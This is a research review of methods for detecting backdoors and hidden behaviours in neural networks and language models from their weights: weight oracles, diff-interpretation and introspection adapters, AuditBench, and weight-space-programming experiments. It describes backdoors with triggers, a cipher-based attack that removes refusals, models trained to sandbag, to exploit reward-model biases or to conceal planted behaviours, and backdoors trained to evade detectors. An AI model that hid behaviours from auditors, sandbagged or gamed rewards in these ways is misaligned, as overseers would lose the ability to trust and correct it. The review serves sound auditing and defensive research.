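An attention head's value matrix W_V determines what information the head takes from a position, and its output matrix W_O determines how the head writes that information into the residual stream at another position. W_V has a Frobenius norm of about 1.6 in clean networks and up to 2.5 when enlarged.

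The oracle learned to answer 17 fixed questions with short answers. One asks whether the MLP has dead neurons, and another whether the weights suggest a shortcut for a specific input. Many of the questions are about quantities that a few lines of code could calculate exactly. For example, the right answer to one of them depends on this ratio, where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices:

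(‖W_V‖ + ‖W_O‖) / (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)

To detect backdoors, the researchers ask 13 of the questions, convert the strength of each possible answer into an anomaly score, and combine the scores. In their examples, a typical clean network scored −55.5 and an obviously backdoored one scored +93.5. The backdoored network that was hardest to detect scored −56.5, slightly less suspicious than the clean one, because the backdoor had barely changed its weights.

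### Results on unseen backdoors

All the test backdoors make a network output a chosen class when a chosen token appears, but the attacks differ in where the trigger goes and how well they hide:

- **First position.** The trigger is the first of the four tokens. Since the network answers from the last position, information about the trigger has to pass through W_V and W_O, which leaves a strong trace there.
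- **Last position.** The trigger is already where the network needs it, so the backdoor can largely bypass attention and use the MLP.
- **Faint.** The trigger is in first position, but the backdoor gets one-fiftieth of the usual weight in training. It typically works only 40% to 90% of the time.
- **Evasive.** The trigger is in first position, and training penalises the network if the statistics used by simple detectors move away from their normal values.

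The headline result is the oracle's average AUROC of 0.93 over five runs, in a test on 50 clean networks and 50 with first-position backdoors. Kabra and colleagues consider the 20% false positive rate mentioned earlier too high for practical use.

On an even mixture of the four attacks, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The table breaks this down and compares the oracle with two fixed statistics. One is the overall size of the weights, and the other combines the strength of the value and output matrices with how far a single link dominates them.

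| Attack | Overall size (AUROC) | Value-output statistic (AUROC) | Weight Oracle (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Evasive | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Faint | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The value-output statistic works on two attacks and fails on the other two, whereas the oracle scores at least 0.74 on all four. The statistic averages 0.67 across the four attacks, and the oracle averages 0.81. Pitzalis and colleagues had previously found that detectors for LoRA adapters failed in a similar way on new attacks.

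It is less clear whether the oracle beats the statistic on the attacks that the statistic suits. In the headline test, the best statistic of this kind scored 0.752 on first-position backdoors and the oracle scored 0.93, but in the table the same statistic scores 0.927 and beats the oracle. The samples are also small. If the mixed test again had 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, there were about 12 backdoored networks per attack, and an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of roughly 0.08. The oracle's lead on last-position and faint backdoors is much larger than that, but the differences on the other two attacks are not.

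The evasive attack is a weak test of the oracle because its penalties targeted the fixed statistics, and no backdoor was trained to fool the oracle itself. Even against the fixed statistics, the penalties only partly worked, since the value-output statistic still scored 0.80.

### How far the oracle generalised

Kabra and colleagues call the detection zero-shot, meaning that the oracle had no backdoored examples to learn from. This is literally true, but the training population prepared the oracle for the backdoors in two ways.

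One is a flaw the researchers call the dominant token. They train a network on its normal task and, at the same time, on a rule that token t leads to class c wherever it appears. A first-position backdoor follows the same rule, but only when t comes first. They call the flaw the closest harmless counterpart to a backdoor and limit their claim accordingly. But someone who found it in a downloaded model would have good reason to call it a backdoor.

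The other is the group of attention flaws, which make up almost a third of the training population and enlarge exactly the matrices that a first-position backdoor has to use. The researchers knew where such a backdoor would appear in the weights, and they designed the flaws and questions accordingly. An auditor facing an unfamiliar attack would not have this advantage.

The way the 13 scores are combined might also depend on labelled backdoors. The figures for the mixed test use a "gap-weighted" average, but the paper doesn't define the gap. If it is the gap between the answers for clean and backdoored networks, choosing the weights for the average required examples of both.

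The 0.93 on first-position backdoors is therefore evidence that the oracle transfers to flaws closely related to those it was trained on. The last-position and faint attacks are better tests of generalisation, and the oracle scores 0.74 and 0.77 on them, which is modest but clearly better than guessing. A perfect score on last-position backdoors might not be possible, because part of the backdoor may be in the embedding table, which the oracle doesn't receive.

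The researchers say that the oracle detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism, and their analysis of its internals supports this. The oracle's output depends about twice as strongly on W_V in backdoored networks as in clean ones. Simple classifiers fitted to the language model's activations separate clean from backdoored networks with an AUROC of 0.88 in the first ten or so layers, compared with 0.93 at the end. Most of the signal is therefore available early, and a much smaller detector might do as well. The researchers did not train a smaller detector on the same harmless flaws, so whether the language model adds anything remains open.

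A detector that relies on correlates can also fail when a network's weights change but its behaviour does not. Attention passes information through W_V and then W_O with no nonlinear step between them, so multiplying W_V (and its biases) by 1.5 and dividing W_O by 1.5 leaves the target's outputs unchanged. But in a clean network, this would raise the norm of W_V from 1.6 to 2.4, about the size that the oracle learned to classify as abnormal.

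*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested other weight readers on changes of this sort. Each target network stores an image of a simple shape, and the reader has to name the shape. One reader, whose design already ignored the order of units, got 96.7% right on the original weights. After the researchers reordered and rescaled the units without changing the stored images, it got 20.0% right, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six shapes. A version that first converted the weights to a standard scale got 95.0% right with or without the changes. Kabra and colleagues report no such check, although their targets would be easy to rescale.

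### Starting from the simulator

If simulation had taught the language model something general about weights, that knowledge should help with diagnosis. Kabra and colleagues tested this by training a second oracle whose matrix P and tags came from the phase-one simulator. On the mixture of attacks, its AUROC was 0.73, lower than the 0.81 of the oracle trained from scratch.

The effect varied greatly between attacks. On first-position backdoors, the AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.974, the best result in the study. On evasive backdoors, it hardly changed (0.822 to 0.806). It fell from 0.744 to 0.566 on last-position backdoors and from 0.774 to 0.496, no better than guessing, on faint ones.

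The researchers attribute this to the simulator having learned to calculate dot products, while most of the questions concern statistics of the weights. The skill helped only with questions about the attention pathway and the stability of the network's confidence. The scores are also close to those of the value-output statistic, which were 0.927, 0.802, 0.516 and 0.445 on the same four attacks. Starting from the simulator probably made the oracle rely more on the strength of that pathway.

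They still see simulation as the natural basis for an oracle that could find cryptographic backdoors by carrying out parts of the target's computation. Neither of their oracles does this yet. Code triggers the simulator's matrix multiplications, and the diagnostic oracle answers questions in a single pass.

### From 250 tokens to 2 million

Kabra and colleagues report that a target has about 2,000 weights, excluding the embedding table. In rows of eight, with one token per row, that makes about 250 tokens. The matrix dimensions they list imply even fewer tokens, because they give only 592 weights in 66 rows.

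If each token represented a row of 4,096 weights, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 2 million tokens. The oracle's base model can take in 32,768 tokens, according to Qwen, so the input would be about 60 times too long. Llama-3.1-8B's longer context would hold about a fifteenth of the input, as in iter.ca's earlier calculation.

A longer context window would not be enough, because attention compares tokens in pairs, and the number of pairs would grow from 62,500 for 250 tokens to about 4 trillion for 2 million. Each token would also have to represent far more weights. In the toy experiments, the oracle represents a row of eight weights with 2,048 numbers, or 256 per weight. For a row of 4,096 weights, it would have one number for every two weights, so it would lose information before it began to process the row.

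Kabra and colleagues expect their method to become impractical beyond a few million weights. They suggest compressing the weights first, but nobody has checked whether the traces of a backdoor would survive. Training the oracle also took about 4,400 target networks with known flaws, and training that many models with 8 billion weights each would be prohibitively expensive.

Both problems are smaller if the meta-model reads only the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. *LoRAcle*, a model published on Hugging Face, compresses a change to a language model with 30 billion weights into 5,376 tokens. Each adapter it was trained on took 16 training steps to make.

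## Adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes

Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracle turns a target's weights into tokens, and larger targets need more tokens. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method that avoids this, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). DIT trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned language model answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it.

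In the WeightDiffQA task, a method receives a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how the two differ, and must answer in English. To make training examples, researchers again choose the answer first. If the answer is "Harry Potter", for instance, they can have another model write replies full of Harry Potter references and fine-tune M on those replies.

### Adding the weights instead of encoding them

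Let δᵢ be the weight difference of the i-th fine-tuned copy, meaning the change that fine-tuning made to M's weights. Each copy M + δᵢ comes with a question qᵢ and the right answer yᵢ. DIT trains a single adapter A, which it adds to every copy, to minimise this loss:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ ; M + δᵢ + A)

Here yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the answer and yᵢ,<ₜ the tokens before it. Suppose the answer "Harry Potter" is two tokens long, and one copy of the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9. That copy adds −ln 0.5 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.80 to the sum. Because all the copies share A and the question, only δᵢ can make their answers differ.

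The method needs no encoder because the order of addition doesn't matter:

(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A

A fine-tuned model with an adapter that makes it describe itself can also be seen as a meta-model, made of the base model and the adapter, that receives a weight difference by having it added to its own weights. A weight difference supplied this way takes up no tokens, however many weights it changes. It also doesn't matter that different pairs of LoRA factors can represent the same weight difference, because only their product BA enters the network.

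In DIT, the language model computes the effect of a weight change whenever it runs, so the adapter only has to turn the result into an answer. An encoder would have to learn from examples what the change does.

### Hidden topics

In the first test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic when the user's message contains a trigger. One adapter makes the model mention the NBA in its replies, but only if the message begins with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by three more digits. The training penalised any departure from the original model's replies when the code was wrong or missing.

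They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these weight differences and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", without the trigger. Another language model compared each answer with the true topic and scored it from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical). The average scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
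| Guessing the topic from its replies to 20 chat questions | 1.38 |
| The same 20 questions, with the trigger | 4.73 |
| DIT, without the trigger | 4.76 |

DIT did as well as a method that had been given the trigger. On four other models, it scored 4.14 to 4.82. An agent that could compare the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B still did poorly after 100 queries.

Each Qwen3-4B weight difference in the training set took 29 seconds to train and cost about 1.6 cents, so all 4,660 cost roughly $75. Most were unnecessary, since the score had already reached 4.73 with 1,165 of them.

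The adapter handled two kinds of distribution shift well. When the trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character, the adapter scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. DIT therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the SEP code. However, the 20 questions without the trigger now scored 2.31, which shows that the random-position backdoors were less well hidden.

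The second shift changed the form of the weight difference. On LoRA adapters of rank 2 to 64, the scores for Qwen3-4B stayed between 4.54 and 4.79. On full fine-tuning, DIT scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen, 31% of the answers got a 5 and 43% got a 1. The fully fine-tuned Qwen scored 1.88 when asked the direct question with the trigger, compared with 3.28 for rank-1 adapters, so full fine-tuning may also have planted the behaviour less firmly.

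### News stories and triggers

For a second test, Goel and colleagues trained each of 8,860 adapters on 100 invented news stories that expand on one headline without containing it. A new DIT adapter had to output the headline. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B, better than the 3.65 achieved by having the fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarise it.

They then tried each DIT adapter on the other kind of weight difference:

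| DIT adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No DIT adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Neither adapter was useful on the other's task. Each had trained on one question and one form of answer, so nothing in its training rewarded a more general skill. To make the test fair, the researchers asked each adapter the question it had trained on and had another model convert its answer to the form the other task required. An adapter that could describe changes in general should still have been able to name the subject of a hundred news stories. Goel and colleagues blame the small size and lack of diversity of the training data.

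DIT also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters on the hidden-topic models to output the three-digit code instead of the topic. These adapters got 0 of 100 codes right for each of five language models. The researchers compare the problem to a program that outputs "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is extremely hard. They admit that this explanation is partly speculative.

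### Introspection Adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, set out to overcome the failure to cross behaviours. They kept DIT's basic design but used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a much more varied training population of 682 fine-tuned copies:

| Category | Copies | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
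| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviours | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractions |
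| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

The researchers trained the main adapter on the first six categories. To limit shortcuts, they removed explicit statements of the rules of thumb from the training replies and mixed ordinary conversations into several categories.

They also added a second training stage to reduce invented reports. They ran the adapter on copies held back from the first stage, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then paired answers about the same copy, one that scored at least 7 and one that scored at least two points lower than the first, and used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

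### AuditBench

The main test was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models made from the same Llama model. It covers 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The researchers planted the behaviour with either sample conversations or 40,000 documents that describe a fictional model behaving that way.

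An investigator, itself a language model, chats with the target and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times per target and compared tools that might help the investigator. Their most successful tools use an auxiliary model to write many prompts. One of these tools, text completion, has the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

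| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful runs | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Activation oracle | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Auxiliary model chooses the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Target writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Text completion | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
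| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter beat the next-best tool by 59% to 53%. Their comparison leaves out the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for text completion, and it is unclear why. If that figure is comparable, the adapter's lead is only one percentage point, and text completion needs neither access to the weights nor specially trained models.

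Text completion works mainly on models that learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models, which may simply be reproducing parts of the documents.

The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%), compared with the investigator's 59%. The investigator probably scored lower partly because it could not distinguish the correct descriptions from the invented ones. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same problem with other tools, which produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or failed to separate from noise.

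### Three other families of models

Shenoy and colleagues next tried nine models that an attacker had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, but only when the requests were written in a cipher. The training data looks harmless or unreadable, so a company that offers fine-tuning as a service might not notice the attack. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per target. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The method identified the missing refusals but never the cipher.

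The grading was generous. One list of five guesses counted as correct although only the second was correct, that the model follows requests without questioning their ethics. The first guess, that the model downplays medical emergencies, was false, and the fourth was that the model refuses some harmful requests, but inconsistently. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to test all five.

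The next target was a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The target's answers acknowledged 16 of these biases with the adapter and two without it. They never mentioned that the purpose of exploiting them all was to get a high score.

The last two targets came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had trained them to underperform on purpose, or sandbag. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter whose training population included sandbagging models. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about the two models and 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. But the details were wrong, and a typical answer was that the model gets questions about current events wrong unless the user supplies a password, which closely follows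 the form of the adapter's training examples. The researchers caution that the adapter may have detected some unrelated similarity between these models and the sandbagging models it had trained on.

### Does wider training solve the problem?

The AuditBench result is a clear advance on DIT's failure to generalise between topics and headlines. The adapter described behaviours that were absent from its training population. Other researchers had trained the models it described, using different methods, and had taught them not to reveal these behaviours.

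However, these models still resemble the training population. In both groups, someone planted a distinct behaviour in the same Llama model with a LoRA adapter, and a sentence such as "I flatter users" is a suitable answer. Shenoy and colleagues didn't test whether their adapter could summarise news stories that a model had learned, so they haven't shown that it can generalise in the way that DIT failed to.

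Their experiments with smaller models suggest that variety alone would not be enough. For Qwen3-14B, they measured how often an answer correctly described the planted behaviour:

| Number of training categories | New behaviours from the training categories | AuditBench behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.5% | 1.9% |
| Five | between the other two values | 10.0% |
| Seven | 64.4% | no further gain |

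The rate also depended on model size. On new behaviours from the training categories, it rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. The researchers consider size the most important of their three changes to DIT.

Another experiment suggests that some of the adapter's correct answers come from a bias towards reporting harmful behaviour. Adding benign role-play to the other training categories reduced the rate of correct answers on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that many benign examples make the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. AuditBench's behaviours are all meant to be concerning, so the bias helps there, but it would produce false alarms on a collection of mostly harmless models.

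When a model has none of the behaviours that the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. The rate of correct answers doesn't measure these false reports, as Shenoy and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work. In one experiment, they trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and it was more than 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a particular behaviour. Such an adapter could help an auditor check a list of guesses, but the researchers don't report its accuracy on outside models.

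### Changes that nobody planted

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to real use. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as customer support, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests as a side effect. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face. To obtain labels, they ran each model with and without its adapter on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories and had another language model score the replies for harmful compliance. An introspection adapter then had to output whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

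They also designed a new kind of adapter. Goel and colleagues had noted that a DIT adapter has no access to the original model and might interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. In a standard introspection adapter, a layer with original weights W₀ and input x computes

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where Δh is the contribution of the fine-tuning and BAx that of the introspection adapter. The new design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), replaces the last two terms with a learned function of W₀x and Δh. It therefore receives the original weights' output and the effect of the fine-tuning as separate inputs.

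The table compares both designs with always giving the most common answer from the training data, and with a probe, an ordinary classifier fitted to the model's activations. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Base model | Most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuned models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
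| | Gemma | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models and new categories | Qwen | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The results only weakly support Yoshida and colleagues' conclusion that introspection generalises to unseen models and categories. When the models were familiar, the adapters had already trained on how each model's safety changed in nine other categories, and changes across categories may well be correlated. When both the models and the categories were new, the standard adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer. DAIA beat that baseline by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma, but the test included only about 20 new models in total.

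The researchers also had the adapters write longer reports on what had changed. In every test, these reports scored higher than those the fine-tuned models wrote without an introspection adapter, and DAIA's scored highest. A probe cannot write reports, which is the main argument for using an introspection adapter when a probe classifies about as well.

### Weights or activations

Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT reads weights or activations. In one sense it reads activations, because of how it is designed. The introspection adapter receives activations at each layer and never receives the weight difference as data, so a change to the weights can influence the answer only by altering the model's computation as it processes the question.

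For example, suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by the rank-1 product baᵀ, so that on an input x it adds b(a·x) to the layer's output. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 5). If x = (2, 3), then a·x = 2 and the change adds (0, 10). If x = (0, 3), then a·x = 0 and the layer's output is the same as before fine-tuning.

If a backdoor worked like this, so that the first entry of x was zero unless the trigger was present, an ordinary question would not reveal it. The introspection adapter could succeed only by changing x, in effect setting off the behaviour without the trigger. Goel and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in DIT, since finding a behaviour requires only setting off some version of it. A meta-model that takes weights as data would receive a and b regardless of x.

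The example also suggests why DIT could name topics but not triggers. The vector b shapes what the model outputs, while a determines when the change acts. But a affects the computation only through the single number a·x, which contains little information about a.

Several experiments suggest that the activations already contain the answer and that the adapter mainly brings it out. Shenoy and colleagues reduced their adapter for Qwen3-14B to a rank-1 change in a single layer, and it kept 68.9% of the full version's performance. Even adding one fixed vector to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct answers, although a fixed vector cannot analyse anything. In a model with a habit of adding safety warnings, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers without any adapter, then faded before the output. The adapter made them persist to the last layer.

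Yoshida and colleagues paired models that fine-tuning had made safer with models it had made riskier, and copied activations from one to the other while the models answered. The answer shifted most when they copied the outputs of the original weights in late MLP layers. Those weights are identical in both models, so the information must have reached them through the activations they take as input.

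*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It tests methods for recovering written instructions, called skill documents, from LoRA adapters that store them. One method, like DIT, trains a second adapter to make the adapted model write out the document. It recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions with the right skill's adapter, but only 1.3% to 1.5% with the wrong one. Another method encodes the weights as data for a separate language model. It recovered 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with a wrong one, so it was producing plausible instructions without using the weights.

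Running the adapter no longer gave an advantage when the adapter had learned only from replies that followed the instructions, without the document itself. The DIT-like method recovered 1% to 2% in this case, and a version trained on 45 such adapters recovered about 7%. Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues also worked with models trained on examples of behaviour, but they had far more models and asked for much shorter answers.

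The comparison does not rule out reading weights as data either. Using only an adapter's weights, Swadha and colleagues could identify which of 237 documents it contained, for all 37 test skills. *LoRAcles*, whose meta-models also take adapter weights as data, reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench.

The word "introspection" may also suggest more than the experiments show. In related work, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that two models often reported such an intervention when the researchers had only manipulated the prompt. The models may have been reacting to anything irregular. A similar reaction could explain a vague report of sandbagging, but not how a model picks out the NBA from thousands of possible topics.

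### One adapter for each base model

An introspection adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. It consists of additions to particular weight matrices, so it doesn't fit a model with matrices of other sizes. It also wouldn't work on a separately trained model with the same architecture, because the activations would have different meanings. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep the same meanings, so a single adapter can serve them all. Goel and colleagues trained separate DIT adapters for each of their five models, and Yoshida and colleagues trained separate ones for Qwen and Gemma.

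Supporting a new base model therefore means making a new set of fine-tuned copies to train the adapter on. This takes little compute for rank-1 changes to a small model, but Shenoy and colleagues say the hundreds of fine-tuned copies and two training stages require a lot of compute upfront. Applying the trained adapter to another fine-tuned copy takes little compute.

The method is also weaker on behaviours the base model already has. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as base models and trained a new introspection adapter for each, without teaching it to report the hidden behaviour. These adapters described the behaviour correctly in 8% and 10% of answers. When the researchers instead planted the same behaviours after training the introspection adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. On the original Llama model, many of the reported behaviours were ones from the training population.

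## General-purpose language models reading weights without special training

In November 2026, several groups reported that general-purpose language models can sometimes tell what a small network does from its weights, given as plain text in a prompt. As far as outsiders can tell, these models, unlike introspection adapters, were not trained on a population of target networks or otherwise taught to do this, but the companies that make them don't publish their training data.

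A general-purpose language model has not been trained on a synthetic weight-reading task, so it cannot fail because of a shortcut learned there. It can still make arithmetic mistakes over thousands of numbers, or guess a game or dataset that it knows from its training text. The relevant test of generalisation is therefore whether it can move from target networks that do something familiar to unfamiliar ones.

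### The experiments by Takehi and colleagues

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues published the first report, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. They use "weight-space programming" to mean a language model reading and writing another network's weights without gradient descent, the usual training method. They mainly tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

The main reading experiment used four small networks trained to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 by 10 grid. Astra was given all 17,253 weights of each network, one network at a time, and asked which game it had learned. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) quotes the prompt from the released logs, including the line "You have no tools: no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run." Astra named all four games correctly and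 reported 99% confidence in its answer for Breakout.

The other reading experiments allowed different kinds of access, which Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, set out one by one:

| What Astra had to identify | Weights in the target | Could write code? | Could run the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
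| The shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| The language a small transformer learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| The sycophantic one of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes, on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |

The sycophancy test is closest to what an auditor would want to know. Fine-tuning had made one of two versions of the language model Gemma 3 sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify that version from the weights, even with code. It succeeded only when it could choose texts and see which words the models attended to, which goes beyond reading weights. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that random guessing would also get three pairs right one time in eight.

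In the language test, the researchers had removed the transformers' input and output layers. Astra had three languages to choose from, and Maier counts six correct answers in six attempts, but Astra's confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. Maier is more impressed by how well Astra did at another task in that experiment, finding the attention heads that copy earlier text. Its list matched the heads the researchers had measured in all three transformers, with no false positives. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method interpretability researchers had already published.

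Takehi and colleagues released all the prompts, replies and code. An audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns confirmed that it had only the tools each experiment allowed.

### Separating reading from editing

In the result that drew most attention, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the model from getting stuck in repetitive loops but did not add mathematical skill.

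Astra could write Python for this task and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal objects that the post presents this result and the game experiment as one ability, although the techniques were quite different. Astra worked from raw numbers without tools only in the tests on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the Qwen edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a fixed direction. Astra worked out the direction from short texts with and without repetition, so the edit may be useful but is not evidence that Astra can read weights.

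### The first layer as a picture

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the game experiment was easier than it sounds. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one cell of the grid. The prompt lists the five kinds: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 inputs each connect to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights (93%) are in the first layer.

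For each input, Goedecke took the 32 weights leading out of it and calculated their overall size:

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Three lines of Python do this for the whole layer, and you can plot the results as five heatmaps of the grid. For Breakout, the agent's map has a bright line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and for Pac-Man, the maze is visible.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain why the maps are so clear. When training adjusts the weight from input i to hidden unit j, the size of the adjustment depends on this gradient, where L is the training loss, xᵢ is the input and hⱼ is the unit's weighted sum:

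∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = xᵢ · ∂L/∂hⱼ

If a kind of object never appears in a cell, xᵢ is always 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the weights keep their small starting values. Each heatmap therefore mostly shows where objects appeared during training, and little about what the network does when they appear.

A Hacker News commenter disputed that people would find the heatmaps obvious, and Goedecke replied that the commenter was probably unfamiliar with toy games of this kind. The disagreement matters for whether Astra is better than humans. It matters less for what Astra reads, because the layout is in the first layer whether or not people recognise it.

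Astra still had to extract the layout without a calculator, which Goedecke describes as superhuman mental arithmetic. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which Astra was given a text file of a picture's pixel colour values, without the picture's width or height. Astra guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, and was right. If it can recover a picture from a list of numbers, it can probably recover a game's map the same way.

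The shape experiment has a similar weakness. Maier notes that the generators' last layer connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights already look much like the shape. Astra also described the shapes as outlines, although the networks draw them filled. Maier considers both experiments weaker evidence because they amount to seven correct answers on problems the researchers designed themselves.

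### Re-runs with shuffled weights

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game and shape experiments with several language models. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps the values but destroys their pattern. A model that was guessing from the prompt would do equally well on the original and shuffled weights.

| Language model | Original weights | Shuffled weights |
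|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 games, 9 of 9 shapes | At chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 games, 8 of 9 shapes | At chance |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 games | 2 of 12 games |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 games | 17 of 116 games |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 of 28 games and shapes | 4 of 14 games and shapes |

Astra and Opus clearly used the weights, but DeepSeek's answers seem to have come mostly from prior assumptions. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

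The repeated runs also show that a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Willison had run Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop once each for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and it answered correctly every time. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game and found that it was right 38% of the time. For Pong, it gave another answer more often than the correct one.

Shuffling all the weights is a limited control because it erases the first-layer map along with everything else. A model that reads only the map and a model that follows the whole computation would both drop to chance accuracy. Scrambling only the later layers would distinguish the two, because it would leave the map intact while destroying the network's strategy.

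### Unfamiliar games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games that were not in the original experiment. They kept the grid, the labelled inputs and the prompt the same, and asked Astra about each network three times. Astra recovered the layout every time but usually missed how the game worked.

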